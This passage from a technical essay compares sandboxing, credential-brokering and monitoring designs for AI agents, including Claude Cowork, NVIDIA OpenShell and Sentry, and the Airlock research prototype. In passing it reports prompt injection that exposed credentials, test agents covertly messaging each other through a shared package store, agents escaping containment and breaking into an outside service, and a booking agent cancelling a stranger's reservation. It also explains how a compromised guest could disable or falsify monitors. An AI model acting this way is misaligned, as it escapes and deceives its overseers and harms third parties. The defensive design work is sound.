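Isolation can also be applied to a secret instead of a whole machine. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as its credentials, so an attacker could get them just by planting text that led Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic later moved the credentials for outside tools to a vault, as *Scaling Managed Agents* describes. A proxy receives a token for the session, finds the matching credential and contacts the service itself.

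Giving the agent a credential with few rights would have been simpler. Anthropic considered this insufficient because it relies on Claude being unable to do much with limited access, which is a less safe assumption with each new model.

Similar designs are now common. Docker keeps credentials on the host and uses them on behalf of its sandboxed agents. Abdollahi and colleagues keep the real credentials in a second virtual machine and give the agent fake ones. But the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software still has no standard practice for handling secrets.

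A proxy doesn't stop a hijacked agent from using the account. *Caging the Agents* acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the agent gets access to the proxy, though not to the keys behind it. This is still much safer than giving the agent the keys, because a stolen key works from anywhere until somebody cancels it, while access through the proxy ends with the session. The proxy can also limit the destination, size and number of requests.

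### Brokers that do only a few things

A broker carries out specific actions for the agent instead of handing over a credential. Suppose the developer wants the coding agent to restart a test server after fixing the bug. With the SSH key, the agent could do anything the developer can do on that server. A broker could keep the key and let the agent request only a restart.

Jin, Guo and Cheung propose a broker of this kind in *CapSeal* (2026). It sends web requests that fit a fixed format, runs SSH actions itself and keeps a log designed to reveal tampering. They have built a prototype but describe only a plan for testing it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker for chains of agents. Whenever one agent passes work to another, the broker issues a short-lived token that covers only the smaller task and that only the receiving agent can use.

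Brokers are a form of restriction, because a policy decides which requests they carry out. They also add software that has to work correctly. OpenAI's package service was effectively a broker for packages, but it did far too much. Anthropic's own allowlist proxy was the part of Cowork that failed. A safer package broker would supply approved packages and have no way to store files or contact an address the agent chooses. It might still have flaws, but it would have much less code that could contain them.

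### What counts as shared writable state

OpenAI could have prevented the message board by giving each run its own package store. Doing so would have followed Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to minimise the mechanisms that users share.

Making a shared store read-only doesn't always stop agents from communicating through it. Wijk and colleagues report that agents noticed one another before any had left a message on the new board, because they could see which packages others had fetched. If a download changes what other runs can see, agents can use downloads to send messages. The safest design gives every run a fixed set of packages chosen in advance, so nothing an agent requests affects other runs. This takes more storage and preparation, and an agent that needs an unexpected library has to do without it or wait.

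OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this environment and now places its remaining network limits in two separate layers. Removing one service isn't enough, though, because test agents later found flaws in nearly every service in the company's offline environment that had an outside connection.

A shared folder is also writable state, and the coding agent needs one unless somebody copies its work out. The developer can reduce the danger by having the agent work on a copy and reviewing the changes before any outside program opens them. Using a virtual machine doesn't help if the agent still writes to the original folder, because the editor and other tools on the laptop will trust the files there.

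### Tying authority to a person and a task

The gym agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation had permission to use the booking service, and no sandbox would have stopped it. CoSAI recommends basing permission for each action on the person behind it, the resource it affects and any conditions. It also recommends that authority only narrow as one agent delegates to another. Under these rules, the gym agent could have cancelled only its own user's booking.

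*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a way to do this with passkeys, login keys that stay inside a device and work only for the service they were made for. A person signs a mandate stating what the agent may do, the agent's key stays in hardware, and a record connects every action to the person who authorised it. The person can also be asked to approve individual actions, though this is best kept for rare and important ones.

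Research on this problem is at an early stage. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers on how an agent gets limited credentials and how a service can tell which person a request comes from. One shows formally that a single agent in a chain whose identity can't be verified undermines the checks on every agent after it. Anthropic hasn't decided whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, but suspects the answer is a mixture.

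Tying authority to a task is a form of restriction, but often the service the agent is using has to enforce it. The gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so a signed mandate would have made no difference. A broker on the agent's side could have checked the booking against the user's name, but only if someone had programmed it to work with that gym's system.

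## Can the two approaches be combined in one design?

How well restriction and isolation work together depends largely on where each policy check runs. Suppose the developer runs the coding agent in a virtual machine, shares the project folder with it, and wants to keep it from changing the project's release scripts. A Landlock rule inside the virtual machine can block changes to the scripts, and so can the file server on the laptop if the developer shares the scripts as read-only. Either works against a careless agent. But if the agent takes over the guest kernel, which enforces the Landlock rule, only the file server will still block the changes.

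A designer therefore needs to ask whether each check runs inside or outside the domain that the agent may take over. Inner checks are still useful because they add little overhead and can reliably identify which program is making a request, at least until the guest kernel is compromised. A file server on the host often has to rely on the guest for this information.

### Claude Cowork

Anthropic designed Claude Cowork for office workers, most of whom can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so it wanted a boundary that was always on and didn't depend on anyone's approval. Cowork's virtual machine uses the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows, and has its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. It can reach only two folders on the user's disk, the one the user chose and one that holds Claude's settings.

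The user can share a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The last option protects against some careless mistakes, but the agent can still ruin a file's contents by writing to it. Company administrators can limit which folders anyone may share. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store. The virtual machine gets a temporary token instead, and cancelling it doesn't affect the user's own login.

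Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in this design. Two operate outside the guest kernel, so they would still work if an agent gained full control of the guest. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic keeps minimal because the outer two provide most of the isolation.

The number of outer mechanisms, two out of six, matters less than what they protect. Anthropic aims to keep a compromised Claude from damaging anything on the computer outside the shared folder, at least until the user adds connectors. If the outer mechanisms achieve that, losing the other four is tolerable. A user who shares an entire home folder gets much less protection from the same design.

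### Moving the agent out of the virtual machine

In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the loop that sends messages to the model and acts on its replies. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception, which avoided the weakness in Claude Code's sandbox. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no agent to help fix the problem.

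Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It says the change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network connections the agent's code can use. That is fair for an agent that does its damage through the commands it runs. But the program that handles the model's replies now runs on the user's computer, so an attacker who found a flaw in it would not need to get past the hypervisor. The design also depends again on a process outside the boundary, and is only as strict as that process.

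Anthropic moved local connectors out of the virtual machine as well. They were harder to audit there, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some had to work with programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like other user-installed software and lets administrators decide which to allow. Each connector has rights on the host that the virtual machine was meant to keep from the agent, which makes it a potential confused deputy.

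*Reference Architecture*, the chipmaker NVIDIA's design for company workspaces, puts the agent and its tools in one virtual machine. It mentions hosting the agent elsewhere only as a possible future version.

### OpenShell and its supervisor

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, separates the agent from the software that makes decisions about it. Abdollahi and colleagues, who built Airlock on top of OpenShell, describe how it handles a network connection:

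1. The agent tries to open a connection. A broker, the small unprivileged process that started the agent, intercepts the call with seccomp and forwards it to a supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the destination against the policy. For some kinds of traffic it also checks the request, so according to NVIDIA it can allow a read and block a write through the same service.
3. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor adds the real credential, opens the connection itself and relays the data.

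The broker also uses Landlock to limit which files the agent can access. An outer fence around the sandbox blocks every network route except the one to the supervisor, so an agent that got past the broker would still have no direct way to the internet.

A fourth component, the policy prover, checks a policy before anyone uses it. It uses formal logic either to prove that the permissions stay within a limit set by the organisation or to find a specific action that would exceed it. This helps guard against rules that are too broad, though it covers only the permissions NVIDIA has modelled. The file and process rules are fixed once the sandbox starts, but administrators can change the network rules while the agent runs.

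NVIDIA has moved enforcement further from the agent. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described the supervisor as running inside every sandbox, next to the agent it was supposed to restrict. By October, NVIDIA (2026) described it as completely separate. How much this separation helps depends on the deployment. If the sandbox and the supervisor are two containers on one machine, they share a host kernel, and an agent that takes over that kernel controls both.

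According to CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents*, NVIDIA says that more than 100 organisations use OpenShell and that it could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. The claim about the break-in is plausible but depends on the policy. A rule that approved the package service without restricting its use would have let those agents through, and even one that allowed only package downloads might have let them use the service to exchange messages.

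### Airlock's second virtual machine

Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft described Airlock in November 2026. It moves OpenShell's supervisor into its own virtual machine and relies on hardware to protect it.

Airlock runs the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. A hypervisor can read all of an ordinary virtual machine's memory, but the processor and its firmware keep a confidential machine's memory and processor state private from the host. Cloud customers use this to protect data from the company that owns the servers. Confidentiality doesn't contain the guest, and a supervisor in the same machine as the agent would be exposed to it. Because Airlock separates the two, the hardware protects the supervisor from the agent as well as from the host.

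The agent's machine can reach the outside only through two devices, one for network connections and one for files. The supervisor's machine serves both and holds the real credentials. The firmware lets the two machines share a region of memory that the host can't read, and stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host.

Landlock limits the agent's file access inside its own machine, and a monitor in the supervisor's machine applies the same rules from outside. The outer monitor also covers every other process in the agent's machine, including the broker. However, the guest kernel supplies the user identity attached to each request, and a compromised kernel could misstate it. After a takeover, the designer should probably count only on the limits that apply to the machine as a whole.

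| What the attacker controls | What Airlock still guarantees |
|---|---|
| The agent's virtual machine, including its kernel | File and network policy, secrecy of the credentials, and an accurate log |
| The host and its hypervisor as well | The same, but the host can delay or stop the work |
| The supervisor's virtual machine | Only the log entries already stored elsewhere |
| The processor or its firmware | Nothing |

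The guarantees exclude physical attacks, misuse of permitted services, and some covert channels. Protecting files on the disk from a malicious host requires a separate system. If an agent found a network route around the supervisor, it still wouldn't have the user's credentials.

### What Airlock costs

Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with OpenShell running in a single virtual machine. Data moved between the agent and the supervisor at 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits per second, 51–70% below the baseline. Even the lowest rate is faster than the test board's 2.5-gigabit network port, so the loss shouldn't slow an ordinary download much. File operations were at most 14% slower, except for small writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue, which took 2.5 times as long.

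They also gave an agent 12 everyday tasks, running each six times in each configuration.

| | One virtual machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Network round trip, 64-byte message | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| Network round trip, 256 KB message | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Average task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
| Part of the task spent on the local system | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds |
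| Average task with full logging | – | 95.0 seconds |

Local work took a third longer under Airlock, but whole tasks took only 7% longer because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The 7% is rough because the agent didn't take the same steps each time. The disk-heavy tasks, for example, took fewer steps with Airlock and finished 4% faster. Nobody checked whether the agent's answers were correct.

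Airlock is a prototype on a development board. No processor with the Arm features it needs was on sale, so the team used a Radxa Rock 5B+, which lacks them, and imitated the protected domain in software. They checked separately, in an emulator, that the design worked as intended. Tests on the board give a rough estimate of speed but can't show that the hardware protection holds. The team argues from the design that Airlock is secure, and their evaluation didn't include an attempt to break it.

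### Isolation also shuts out the monitors

Companies' usual security software couldn't detect what Claude was doing in Cowork because Claude ran inside a virtual machine, which looks like a single opaque process to software on the host. A sandbox that shares the host's kernel has less of this problem because that kernel handles the agent's file accesses and connections.

The monitor can run in several places, each with a different blind spot.

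| Where the monitor runs | What it can record | If the occupant takes over the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the virtual machine | Programs, files and connections | The occupant may disable it or falsify its records |
| At the machine's connections | Requests that leave the machine | It keeps working |
| On a separate chip | Network traffic and the contents of memory | It keeps working, but has to interpret memory the occupant controls |

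For company workspaces, NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* places ordinary security software inside the virtual machine and collects a second set of records from outside it. If the agent gains full control of the virtual machine, the operator still has the outside records and can block the user's login, shut the machine down and rebuild it from a clean image. The design treats a compromised hypervisor as the cloud provider's responsibility.

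Airlock logs every file the agent opens and every connection it makes, and sends the records to an online ledger that nobody can rewrite. Each new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger confirms its record, which adds about a quarter of a second, or 3.8 seconds over an average task with 14.6 such connections. Airlock sends file records every two seconds without delaying the agent. If an attacker later takes over the supervisor's machine, only the last few seconds of unsent records are at risk. But the log doesn't record what the agent computes between opening files and making connections.

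*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes the third option. Sentry runs on a data processing unit, a separate processor that sits on the server's only route to the model. It decrypts and checks the agent's traffic, and reads the memory of the agent's container or virtual machine to identify what is running there. NVIDIA says Sentry can cut off an agent within milliseconds. That would have been valuable in September, when OpenAI's kill switch failed during an escape. But a quick cut-off helps only if Sentry recognises the misbehaviour, which NVIDIA's figure doesn't measure.

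Reading a guest's memory also conflicts with confidential computing, whose purpose is to keep that memory private. A company that runs its own servers may prefer being able to inspect the agent, while one renting servers from somebody it doesn't trust may prefer privacy and will then have to rely more on records from the connections.

### How independent the layers are

Suppose a design has two layers, each of which fails 1% of the time, and that harm follows only if both fail together. If the failures are independent, that happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000. Now suppose that half of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both. That cause alone makes them fail together 0.5% of the time, about 50 times as often as before. More generally, if each layer fails with probability *p* and a share *s* of the failures have a common cause, the chance that both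 fail is approximately:

*sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| A tenth | 0.11% |
| Half | 0.5% |
| All | 1% |

These numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the real failure rates. But the first term quickly outweighs the second, so removing a shared cause usually helps more than adding another layer. A third layer with the same weakness would leave the 0.5% almost unchanged.

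In these designs, several shared causes could make both protections fail. When OpenShell runs the sandbox and the supervisor as two containers, a compromised host kernel can undo both. Airlock removes that dependency, but its two virtual machines run the same version of Linux. The agent can only send requests to the second kernel, so it can't attack that kernel in the same way as the first, but a flaw in the code that handles those requests could still be present in both.

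The two layers can also fail together if they share a configuration. Airlock uses one file-access policy for both its Landlock rules and its outside monitor, so the monitor still protects the files if the agent breaks Landlock. But if the developer mistakenly allows access to the folder that holds the SSH key, both layers allow it even though they are working correctly.

The administrator can also be a shared cause of failure. OpenShell's gateway manages the policies for many sandboxes, so one person's mistake or one stolen login could loosen all of them. The policy prover offers some protection if somebody other than the policy's author sets the limit it checks against. If the same person writes the policy and sets the limit, the prover will catch slips but not that person's misunderstandings.

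The calculation also applies only when either layer would be enough to prevent the harm. NVIDIA says its workspace has three layers and that if you "strip any one", the others "stop being sufficient". Taken literally, that means the layers aren't backups for one another. If each independently failed 1% of the time, the chance that at least one had failed would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Layers that deal with different threats can all be necessary, but a designer shouldn't multiply their failure rates.

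### Do more layers make a design safer?

Every layer is also software to write, configure and update, and an occupant may be able to attack it. Airlock adds about 12,600 lines of code. About three quarters of that code runs in the supervisor's machine or the firmware, where a flaw could break the boundary, and the supervisor's machine also needs a Linux kernel. Anthropic's experience supports this objection, since the components that failed were ones it had built itself.

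The objection is more serious when an occupant gains more by taking over the new layer. Landlock rules inside a virtual machine add little danger, because if they fail, the occupant is still inside the virtual machine, roughly where it would have been without them. A supervisor that holds credentials and has its own network connection is much more dangerous if the occupant takes it over, and so is a gateway such as Sentry's, which decrypts the traffic of the agents behind it. Code like this should be small and accept as few kinds of request from the occupant as possible.

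Airlock does fairly well by this standard. Its new code is exposed, but the agent can send requests to only two devices, and a machine other than the host answers them. In Cowork, the host itself has to serve the shared folder. Trusting Airlock's new code also replaces some trust in a much larger body of code, because the policy no longer depends on the host's kernel or hypervisor.

On the whole, another layer is worth adding when the agent can't reach it and it doesn't rely on something that the existing layers all rely on. An extra check inside the guest is worth having if it adds little overhead, mainly as protection against careless and hijacked agents. For the coding agent on the laptop, the developer can get most of the benefit from a standard virtual machine by keeping the credentials on the host and having the host enforce the read-only folders. A second, hardware-protected machine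 makes more sense for a laboratory testing a model that might take over the first machine, once a processor that can run it exists.
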